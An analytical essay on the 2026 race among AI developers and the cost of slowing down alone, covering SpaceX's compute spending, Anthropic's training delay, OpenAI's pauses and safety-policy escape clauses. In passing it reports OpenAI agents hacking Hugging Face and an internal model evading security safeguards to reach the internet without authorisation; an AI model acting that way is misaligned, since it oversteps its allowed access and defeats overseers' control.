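Grok is competitive but not the best. Tunguz reports in *SpaceXAI spent $18b of capex last quarter, $16b of it on AI* that Grok 4.5 came out in July and ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Musk planned to release Grok 5 before the end of 2026, after training it on all the data SpaceX has produced in 25 years. SpaceX bought Cursor, which has millions of users, with shares. Its newest product is Grok Bot, an agent that companies can use as a kind of virtual employee. Musk told investors in October that he had never seen a product grow so fast.

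SpaceX signed its first large computing leases in the spring, and within months they were bringing in more than its own AI products.

### The third quarter of 2026

SpaceX's revenue rose 161% from a year earlier to $14.6 billion, as Wheatley (2026), in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*, reported from the company's release. More than half came from AI, which SpaceX now calls its "Super Intelligence" business. 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the results and the call with investors, gives the breakdown:

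| Business | Revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $7.56 billion | $431 million |
| Starlink and other connectivity | $5.25 billion | $2.37 billion |
| Rockets | $1.77 billion | −$7 million |

SpaceX's capital expenditure for the quarter was $19.6 billion. Of this, $16.4 billion went to AI, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), which took the figure from SpaceX's filing. SpaceX invested more in AI in those three months than xAI had in all of 2025. The AI spending was also more than three times the AI business's quarterly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

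SpaceX measures its compute in gigawatts (GW), meaning the electrical power that its installed AI chips draw, without cooling. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. Musk's endorsement of pacing fell between two calls with investors, so his plans before and after it are easy to compare:

| | August 4 | October 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, October to December | About $18 billion | $35 billion to $40 billion |
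| Compute at the end of 2026 | Over 2 GW | 2.5 to 3 GW |
| Compute at the end of 2027 | Closer to 10 GW than 5 | At least 13 GW |

According to figures Gerut cites, SpaceX would spend between $83 billion and $88 billion in 2026, compared with the about $70 billion analysts had expected before the October call. The higher figure is better evidence of intentions than Amazon's budget, which hardly changed after September. SpaceX may have been negotiating for the extra chips since the summer, but Musk could have held the plan steady.

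Investors gave Musk little reason to slow down. SpaceX's shares fell more than 7% after the August report (Fortune, *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion*, 2026), when the AI business was still losing money. They rose more than 8% after the October report.

It is unclear whether SpaceX can build this much, so the targets are better evidence of Musk's intentions than of the company's future capacity. SpaceX had 1.7 GW at the end of September, only 0.3 GW more than in June. Adding 10 GW in 2027 would require building about eight times as fast. In the investment newsletter *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) used SpaceX's own figures to estimate that this would cost at least $225 billion.

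### Colossus and its tenants

SpaceX's main data centres are Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, in and around Memphis, Tennessee. IT之家's *马斯克秀SpaceXAI公司AI算力，目标6个月跻身行业领先* (2026) reported the chip counts Musk published on September 25: 230,000 Nvidia processors in Colossus 1 and 550,000 in Colossus 2. He planned to add another 660,000 to Colossus 2 by the end of December. In October he told investors that he often spent four days a week in Memphis to get the site running.

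Anthropic, the largest known tenant, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a lower fee for the first two months. The full rate is $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter. Google's lease began in October. The company pays $920 million a month until June 2029, or about $30 billion altogether, according to techyes' *Spacex* (2026). Google, which owns far more computing capacity than SpaceX, described the deal as a short-term way to meet surging demand.

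Those totals depend on the tenants staying, but both can leave at 90 days' notice, according to Beyond The Hype's *SpaceX Tesla AI Buildout Looking Super Risky* (2026). By August, SpaceX had announced $14.1 billion in contracted cloud services (Fortune, *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*, 2026), and it has since signed another $6.7 billion for six months starting in October.

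Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, said in August that new computing was paying for itself in less than a year. Few investments pay back that quickly. A company that rented out computing and had no interest in who built the best model would want to keep building for as long as those terms lasted. Musk judges success in AI by revenue per chip, and Ehsan (2026) suggests in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* that SpaceX might do best on this measure by helping its rivals win.

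### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX plans to run data centres in orbit but has none there yet. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. In June, days before its share listing, it showed a design for the first version, which Musk called a draft. SpaceX now calls the satellites Starmind and plans to start launching them in 2027.

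Satellites can get almost constant sunlight and don't need local building permits. But they have no air or water to carry heat away, so they must radiate it from large panels, and broken chips are hard to repair.

Each Starmind satellite would carry the equivalent of one Nvidia rack with 72 processors. SpaceX would need more than 6,000 of them to match the 440,000 processors it wants to put in a single training cluster on the ground. A fleet that size is conceivable, since SpaceX had about 10,200 Starlink satellites in orbit at the end of June, but the plan depends on Starship, its new rocket, which first reached orbit in late September. In August Musk thought Starship would probably fly at least once a day within a year, but by October he expected one flight a week in the first half of 2027 and two a week in the second. Orbital computing is therefore unlikely to affect how fast anyone develops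 AI in the next year or so.

### Musk's record on slowing AI

Musk has worried about AI for longer than most people who build it, and has twice responded by helping to start an AI developer. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He had registered xAI earlier that month. When he introduced it in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so xAI would build it.

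In August 2024 Musk backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. His support is probably the best evidence in his favour, because the bill would have applied to xAI's future models as well as its competitors'.

Berkowitz wrote that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That overlooks the 2023 letter, which Musk signed, unless Berkowitz meant calls by the companies themselves. Musk said "Dario is right" but made no commitments. Huamani reports that he later added that he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time".

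Thirteen days after that endorsement, in the post that listed his chips, Musk wrote that SpaceXAI was only three years old, compared with six to ten years for Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it could take the lead in about six months if it kept its momentum. Four days later xAI signed the White House accord. In his opening remarks to investors on October 20, Musk announced a plan to finish the world's most powerful training cluster by the middle of 2027, which he hoped would make Grok possibly the best model. He didn't mention pacing in those remarks. By late November he was reportedly telling staff that SpaceX was falling behind.

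### Letting competitors review each other's models

Musk made his one specific proposal for making AI safer before Amodei's essay came out. In a summer interview with the *Economist*, which Huamani quotes, he suggested that the heads of the main developers meet to discuss safety and that competitors test each other's models. He doubted that government officials understood the technology well enough to decide whether to release a model, but he thought competitors with "a week or two to review a new model" could find problems and would want to keep each other honest.

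Anthropic and OpenAI have tried something similar. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that some of OpenAI's models cooperated too readily with harmful requests, while OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer factual questions. Competitors can therefore find real faults in each other's models, but both companies had volunteered, the models were already on sale, and neither company could block a release.

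That power would worsen a reviewer's incentives. A rival gains from any delay, so it would have a reason to exaggerate faults. Two companies that expect to review each other again might go easy on each other. SpaceX would also have a conflict of interest, because it collects rent from Anthropic and Google but not, as far as anyone has reported, from OpenAI, which Musk has sued. Someone neutral would have to decide which faults were serious enough to stop a release, and would then be acting as the regulator Musk wanted to avoid.

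Like other release delays, a review does little to slow the growth of capabilities. If a developer finishes a new model every eight weeks and each one spends two weeks in review, customers get every model two weeks late but still get a new one every eight weeks. Reviews of frequent small updates could become nearly continuous. On August 4, Musk expected to release Grok 4.6 the following week and Grok 4.7 two or three weeks after that, so his rivals might have spent most of August testing them.

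The proposal could still help with pacing indirectly. Reviewers would learn how capable a rival's unreleased AI system was, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that knowledge makes a slower pace easier to sustain. For this to work, the review would need to happen when a developer finishes training a system rather than right before selling it.

### What explains the building

The least generous explanation is that Musk says one thing and does another. He wants everyone to develop AI more slowly, but he also wants to overtake the leaders within six months, which would require Grok to improve faster than their models do. The restrictions he has supported would usually have affected his rivals more than him. The 2023 letter would have stopped companies that were ready to build something better than GPT-4, when xAI had no model. In 2026, a limit on the most capable models would again have restricted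 his rivals first. His support for SB 1047 doesn't fit this pattern, and neither the letter nor the 2026 endorsement proves that he was insincere, since he may believe in the danger and also see that the remedy helps him.

Musk may instead want to slow down but refuse to do it alone. This matches his suggestion that the heads of the companies meet, and what he said when he introduced xAI. In the earlier worked example, a company that would itself lose 300 in a catastrophe would slow down if it expected its rival to slow down too. But in that example the two companies split the market equally after a joint slowdown, and SpaceXAI is behind.

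If a joint slowdown left SpaceXAI with a market share of only 20, its payoff would be 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 300 = 4. If it raced while its rival slowed, it would do better with any share above about 58. A company in this position might keep racing even after everyone else agreed to stop. It would be easier to persuade if the slowdown held back the leaders and let others catch up, but then the leaders might refuse.

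There may be less of a conflict than the spending suggests. Amodei's version of pacing doesn't require anyone to stop building data centres, and most of SpaceX's chips aren't for training Grok. In August, Musk guessed that about 10% of the coming capacity would be used for that. SpaceX would use the rest to run models for customers or rent it to others. Like Amazon, it could still make a great deal of money from existing models even if every developer improved them more slowly. Its tenants might use the chips for training, but they would be responsible for pacing it.

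This accounts for most of the $16.4 billion, but not for the training cluster. Ten per cent of 13 GW is 1.3 GW, about three-quarters of all the compute SpaceX had in September, so training could become a small share of its computing and still grow substantially. Leasing is compatible with pacing, but trying to build the world's most powerful training cluster in about eight months is much harder to reconcile with it, unless Musk intends to slow down only when the others do.

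### What would settle it

The most useful figure would be how much compute SpaceX uses to train Grok, in gigawatts rather than as a percentage. If it stayed flat while the leases grew, Musk would be acting mainly as a landlord. SpaceX hasn't published this figure, but the outside evaluators that xAI accepted in the White House accord could check it if they had enough access.

Anthropic's training delay has also made it easier to test whether Musk is waiting for others to go first. If he responded by delaying a Grok training run for safety reasons, that would be good evidence that he meant what he said in September. Using the time to catch up would suggest that he didn't, though a company in fourth place might want more than one short delay from one rival before slowing down itself.

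The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out* reports that Musk replaced several data centre leaders after concerns about civil engineering. The rocket engineers who took over may build more slowly, according to The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*. If civil engineering problems delay the training cluster, the delay would not be evidence of Musk's views on AI.

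He could also try his proposal without waiting for an agreement, by giving Anthropic and OpenAI two weeks of access to Grok 5 before its release. He would lose little by doing so, and a refusal would be hard to explain.

The leases may provide another test of SpaceX's priorities. Beyond The Hype expects Google to leave within months and Anthropic sometime in 2027. If either did, SpaceX would have hundreds of megawatts of idle chips. It would use them to train Grok if it were determined to win the race, whereas a company acting as a landlord would look for another tenant or order fewer chips for the following year.

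## How much it costs a developer to slow down alone

The earlier worked example assumed, for illustration, that a company that slowed down alone would keep only 20 of a market worth 100. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their work without an agreement, and the US government forced Anthropic to take two models off the market for almost three weeks. These cases suggest that a leading developer loses much less from a delay of a few weeks than the example assumes, but none of the leaders has tried a long delay.

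### Customers

A developer that delays training its next model can keep selling its current ones. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that Anthropic's delay didn't affect the models already on sale. The developer loses the extra business the new model would have brought in, and perhaps some customers who leave for a better model elsewhere.

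Businesses don't often switch AI developers. For its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, surveyed companies that build with AI models. In the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing developer, and only 11% had switched to a different developer. At that rate, about 1.3% of customers would switch in any six weeks.

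But market shares moved much faster than this suggests. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. Much of that change probably came from new customers and new uses. A developer with an older model may therefore keep most of its customers but miss much of the growth.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what that growth is worth. Its revenue rose about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, to $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is an increase of about $5.4 billion in 13 weeks. If a six-week delay set all of this growth back by six weeks, Anthropic would lose about $2.5 billion a quarter, or 15% of its third-quarter revenue, until it caught up. The real loss is probably smaller, because some of the growth comes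 from customers finding new uses for existing models. But the estimate leaves out customers who switch permanently to a rival.

### The June withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Some customers looked for alternatives, and Cohere saw "huge" interest. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 144% in the second quarter, which included nearly all of the withdrawal. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, when the models were back on sale.

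These figures don't show that the withdrawal did no harm, or that the harm came later. The models were missing for only 19 days of a 91-day quarter, and Anthropic may have gained most of its new revenue before June 12. Percentage growth also tends to fall as a company gets bigger. Quarterly revenue rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, a much smaller slowdown than in percentage terms.

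At the time, OpenAI was also limiting the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers leaving Anthropic therefore had fewer good alternatives than if Anthropic had withdrawn the models by choice. Measuring the damage would require daily sales figures and an estimate of what sales would have been without the withdrawal.

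### The research lead

Leads among the top developers are short. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many tests. Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI and put off work on advertising and other products to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 23 days after Gemini 3. The episode shows why developers worry about losing even a few weeks, but also that a company can fall behind and recover quickly.

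A delay of the same length now sets a developer back further than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On that estimate, Anthropic would lose as much progress in a six-week delay now as in a 12-week delay a year earlier.

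Accelerating progress doesn't necessarily make lost time harder to recover. A developer that falls six weeks behind a rival on the same path stays six weeks behind, even as the gap between their models' abilities widens. The danger is that the rival will do something irreversible during those six weeks, such as signing up most of the customers or, in the extreme case that *Racing to the Precipice* models, building an AI that decides everything.

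### Staff, investors and influence

A slowdown could drive away researchers who want to work on the most capable models, but several of the people who left publicly in 2026 worked on safety. OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people with safety backgrounds by the time it announced a pause in August. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought even more researchers would have left without the pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In September Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he didn't want to contribute to a race between it and OpenAI (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

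A developer can therefore lose staff by racing as well as by slowing down. It's hard to say which loses more, because researchers who leave for a faster company have little reason to announce it.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on November 30, the day Amodei disclosed its delay. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown, but investors may have bought shares because of them. The rise is decent evidence that investors didn't consider a six-week delay a disaster, but very weak evidence that they would reward a longer one.

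Finally, a developer that slows down alone could lose influence. Amodei thinks a developer in second place has less power to improve its rivals' practices. On September 12, within hours of his first essay, Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). But Anthropic hadn't matched OpenAI's August pause. Days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In these two cases, how much a developer had to give up to adopt a measure seems to have mattered at least as much as who proposed it.

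### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to make time for alignment and security work. Amodei says that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic is also making changes that will outlast the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that make its models more capable. It is cleaning up its training data and has started to require a safety review of any important algorithmic advance before using it in training, according to InfoQ's *“真希望谷歌把他们碾碎”* (2026), a Chinese account. Anthropic now requires its most sensitive models to be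 trained and run on tightly restricted computers. It has held back some public releases until it can improve the classifiers that detect misuse.

The salaries are a minor part of the cost. At the $400,000 a year that Karpf gives for entry-level jobs, 100 people cost $40 million a year, which is less than Anthropic earned every six hours in the third quarter. Anthropic also gives up the research those people would otherwise have done, and it has to keep paying for the computing it has already ordered.

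Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead if it were three months ahead of its closest rival, and more than two-thirds if it were two months ahead. This holds only if the rival doesn't slow down and the new model arrives a full six weeks late. But Anthropic can improve its data and training methods while it waits, which might save time later.

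*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), estimated that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic's delay. If he's right, Anthropic may have lost little of its lead over OpenAI, though Google could still have gained on both.

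Critics have raised three main objections to taking the delay as a real sacrifice:

- **It came after the stock listing.** Amodei disclosed the delay 11 days after Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, so the company already had investors' money. If it had made the decision before the listing, investors could reasonably complain that they should have known. Amodei writes only that Anthropic "recently decided". The money made a delay easier to afford, but didn't make the lost research time any cheaper.
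- **It is short.** In September Amodei thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that.
- **Outsiders can't easily check it.** A LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would throw away trust for very little gain, and a third expected that someone would blow the whistle.

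The third objection is the most serious because it also applies to longer delays. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could answer it by comparing the original training schedule with what the company did, if Anthropic let them see the schedule and publish what they found.

OpenAI responded within hours but did not offer a delay of its own. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as safety improves. They also want developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. They argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Sacks attacked Amodei's proposed legislation. Some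 users were hostile to both companies, including one who wrote under Amodei's post that he hoped Google would crush them.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's second measure, the 14-day wait, applies only to research on making later models more capable. Once Anthropic has established that a new model is safe, staff can use it immediately for alignment, cybersecurity and other safety work. The wait is meant to stop the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a new model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends. It also gives people time to study the model first. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

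The wait costs less than 14 days of progress, because researchers still have the previous model. Suppose that the new model would let them work *s* times as fast as the old one. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 14/*s* days with the new one, so they fall behind by:

days lost = 14 × (1 − 1/*s*)

Anthropic loses about 2.3 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, seven days if it doubles the speed of research, and 11 days if it makes research five times as fast. A company that trained four such models a year would lose between about nine days and six weeks. The rule therefore causes little delay now but will cause more as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when a speed limit matters most.

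Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. The distinction can be hard to draw. Better tools for finding mistakes in code, for example, would help both a security team and a team training the next model. An evaluator would need to see what employees were using the model for, as well as when they first got access.

### OpenAI's pauses and its postponed listing

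OpenAI had slowed down earlier, under more pressure. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then tested an unreleased model, Astra, and found that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on August 7 that it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its safety policy required.

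OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give a total figure.

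OpenAI estimated that its ongoing monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. If it had to fit both onto the same chips, it could do about one-sixth less of the original work. Over a year, the affected projects would lose about two months of computing, much more than they would lose in a single two-week pause.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after it announced the slowdown. By September 11 demand was so high that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The delay hadn't destroyed interest in the product, but the closed sign-ups mostly show that OpenAI was short of computing capacity, and nobody knows how many customers it would have gained by releasing Astra in August.

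The day after that report, Altman postponed OpenAI's share listing, citing its safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been preparing to go public. Anthropic's listing gives some idea of how much OpenAI might raise. If OpenAI had to borrow $80 billion for six months instead, at 5% interest, the delay would cost it $2 billion. It could lose far more if investors became less enthusiastic about AI before it listed, or gain if its value rose.

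Postponing its listing doesn't by itself slow AI development, since OpenAI can keep training models as a private company. It could make a slowdown easier, because the company won't have to explain a weak quarter to public shareholders. Altman may have had other reasons to wait, so the decision is only weak evidence of how much OpenAI would give up for safety.

### Escape clauses in safety policies

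OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that required it to slow work on Astra, also contains the April 2025 clause about less careful rivals. OpenAI promised to meet four conditions before relaxing its own requirements:

- It would confirm that the risks had really changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
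- It would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions make the clause narrower than a general permission to follow the least careful company, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. The clause may change, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation when it revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It wrote that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some protections do little for society unless everyone uses them. This makes sense for guarding model weights, because if only one of three companies with equally dangerous models protects its weights, a thief can steal from the other two. It makes less sense for preventing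 a company's own agents from escaping, which reduces the danger whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone when it revised its policy in February 2026. In the new text, it argues that one developer pausing while less careful ones continue "could result in a world that is less safe". Even without the promise, Anthropic slowed down by itself nine months later, when it delayed its next training run.

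According to the argument in Anthropic's policy, slowing down alone reduces safety as well as hurting the developer commercially. RogerDearnaley illustrates this with a developer that thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it gets there first, but only 60% if a rival does. Suppose it has an even chance of being first, so the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If a delay cuts its chance of being first to 40%, the overall figure drops to 68%. But if it uses the time to raise its own 80% to 85%, the overall figure returns to 70%, and any further improvement makes the delay worthwhile. Even a developer that accepts the argument should therefore slow down if the extra time would make its own AI sufficiently safer. The starting numbers are guesses, and a company can easily believe that it would be more careful than its rivals.

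These clauses are good evidence that developers feel pressure from one another. Companies had to defend them in public, and would have had little reason to write them if they expected to lose nothing by showing restraint. But the clauses don't show how much a developer would lose. A shop that promises to match any competitor's prices is clearly worried about losing customers, but nobody can tell from the promise how many would leave. The shop may not know either, and can make the promise just in case. A developer also has a reason to exaggerate the danger of falling behind, because a policy with an exception gives it more freedom than one without.

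OpenAI slowed down in August while Anthropic carried on, even though OpenAI's policy had an escape clause. This doesn't settle how much a developer loses by slowing down alone, because the clause was written for a rival that released a dangerous system without strong safeguards, and Anthropic maintained that its safeguards were strong.

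## How cloud and space companies' spending affects the pace of AI development

Developers order computing years before they know how many customers they'll have, and they commit to paying for most of it whether or not they use it. Anthropic, for example, still had to pay for computing during the weeks when it put off training its next model. These commitments help suppliers such as Amazon and SpaceX justify building more capacity, but they also leave developers with bills that only fast growth can cover. How much this speeds up AI development depends on whether growth requires more capable models and whether more computing makes those models arrive sooner.

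### How contracts, shares and loans create pressure

A large data centre usually takes more than a year to build, so suppliers have to start long before their customers need the chips, and developers have to guess how much computing they will need. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little computing, and may not earn enough to pay if it orders too much. He said the company plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile, which growth should beat about nine times in ten.

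Suppliers want long contracts because a half-empty data centre loses money. By November 2, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion. Its contract with Google's cloud business alone is worth about $121.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic wrote in a draft filing that if it uses less than it promised, "we must pay Google the difference" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*).

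AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) attributes about $213.8 billion of the $895 billion to agreements that include a right to cancel or depend on conditions, such as whether a supplier can raise the money to build. Anthropic can't easily get out of the remaining $680 billion or so.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage, many of which can stop with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

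Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion amounts to about $68 billion a year. The company has committed to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, and then an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Its revenue would have to rise by more than 70% to cover the later payments alone. But revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The commitments therefore don't force Anthropic to rush out a model in any particular month, but they would become dangerous if growth stalled for a year or more.

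A developer can grow for a while by selling its existing models to more people, but prices tend to fall. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. A better model helps keep prices up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan built on recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. He also concludes that Anthropic wouldn't pace itself alone, apart from admitting evaluators. Anthropic announced the training delay a month later, so the filing was an imperfect guide to what the company would do.

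Fixed payments also make extra training look cheap. Once Anthropic has agreed to pay for a chip, using it for another experiment costs only the revenue Anthropic could have earned by using it to serve customers in that time. That revenue may be almost nothing when few customers are online.

Shares and loans also tie the companies together. Amazon may still invest $15 billion in Anthropic, which would cover about 16 months of Anthropic's minimum payments to AWS if those payments were spread evenly over the contract. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, may provide $42 billion in financing and Google another $20 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of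 which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped making its lease payments, Broadcom could have to pay the lenders.

Gerut cites analysts who expect SpaceX's debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. At 5%, the interest on $350 billion would be $17.5 billion a year, about 30% of SpaceX's current annualized revenue, so the company couldn't leave many chips idle for long.

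Lenders and landlords mostly care whether a developer pays, not how it earns the money. They push it to build more capable models only if new models are the best way to earn that money.

### What six weeks of computing costs

Six weeks' share of the $70.7 billion is about $8.2 billion, far more than Anthropic's delay could have wasted, because the company postponed only the pretraining of one model and kept using its chips for everything else.

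Research takes most of Anthropic's computing. Kahn reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on serving customers, which would make research's share about 80%. The expense figures that AdValorem quotes imply a smaller total and a share closer to 73%. Research includes thousands of experiments as well as the training of the next model.

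Suppose pretraining would have used a fifth of Anthropic's computing, or $1.6 billion over the six weeks. Anthropic loses that money only if the chips stand idle. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion, or about $2.3 billion every six weeks, on computing rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing under its long contracts. If Anthropic used the training chips for some of that work instead, it would save more on rentals than the $1.6 billion the chips cost.

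In practice, the rentals may not expire at the right time. Training clusters also have expensive networks that most customers' requests don't require. But Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years developing to move work between different suppliers' chips, which should make the switch easier. If a third of the freed computing still went to waste, the loss would be about $530 million, or 3% of a quarter's revenue. By the earlier estimate, delayed growth might cost much more, at $2.5 billion a quarter.

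Under its contracts, a delay of a few weeks would cost Anthropic little, but a delay of two years would be risky. If the company moved all its research computing to customers, it would have about four times as much capacity to sell them. Amodei isn't proposing to stop all research, so the real increase would be smaller, but Anthropic would still have to find many new buyers for ageing models while more chips arrived every year.

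### Race or demand?

If one of Amazon's rivals in cloud computing decided to build less, Amazon's response would depend on why it builds. If it builds mainly because customers are waiting, it should build more, since some of the rival's customers would need to go elsewhere. If it builds mainly for fear of falling behind, it could build less too. Economists call the two companies' investments strategic substitutes in the first case and strategic complements in the second.

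In early 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had abandoned data centre projects in the United States and Europe, and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. This was a rough test of what happens when one large company cuts back. Microsoft had also let OpenAI seek computing capacity from other providers, and in November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS. Amazon spent $128 billion on capital projects in 2025, well above the roughly $100 billion it had planned in February.

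This supports the demand explanation only moderately, because Microsoft gave up particular sites while its total spending kept rising, and Meta may have wanted the extra capacity for its own race with OpenAI. Microsoft's small cut in October 2026 is a weaker test because late deliveries caused it and Amazon had no time to respond.

Prices are better evidence of whether suppliers have overbuilt. If they had built far more than customers wanted, computing at short notice would be cheap, but Anthropic is paying a large premium for it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of the research group's work, includes an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. AWS has also sold most of its 2027 capacity in advance.

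But some of Amazon's customers, such as Anthropic, buy chips partly to keep up with rivals like OpenAI, and Amazon records these purchases like any other demand. Running models for customers brings in more than half of AWS's AI revenue, so training and research could bring in somewhat less than half. Amazon seems to be building in response to demand, but its customers' rivalry with other developers probably accounts for a good part of that demand. SpaceX's leases fit the same pattern, but the large cluster it is building to train Grok is better explained by its own rivalry with other developers.

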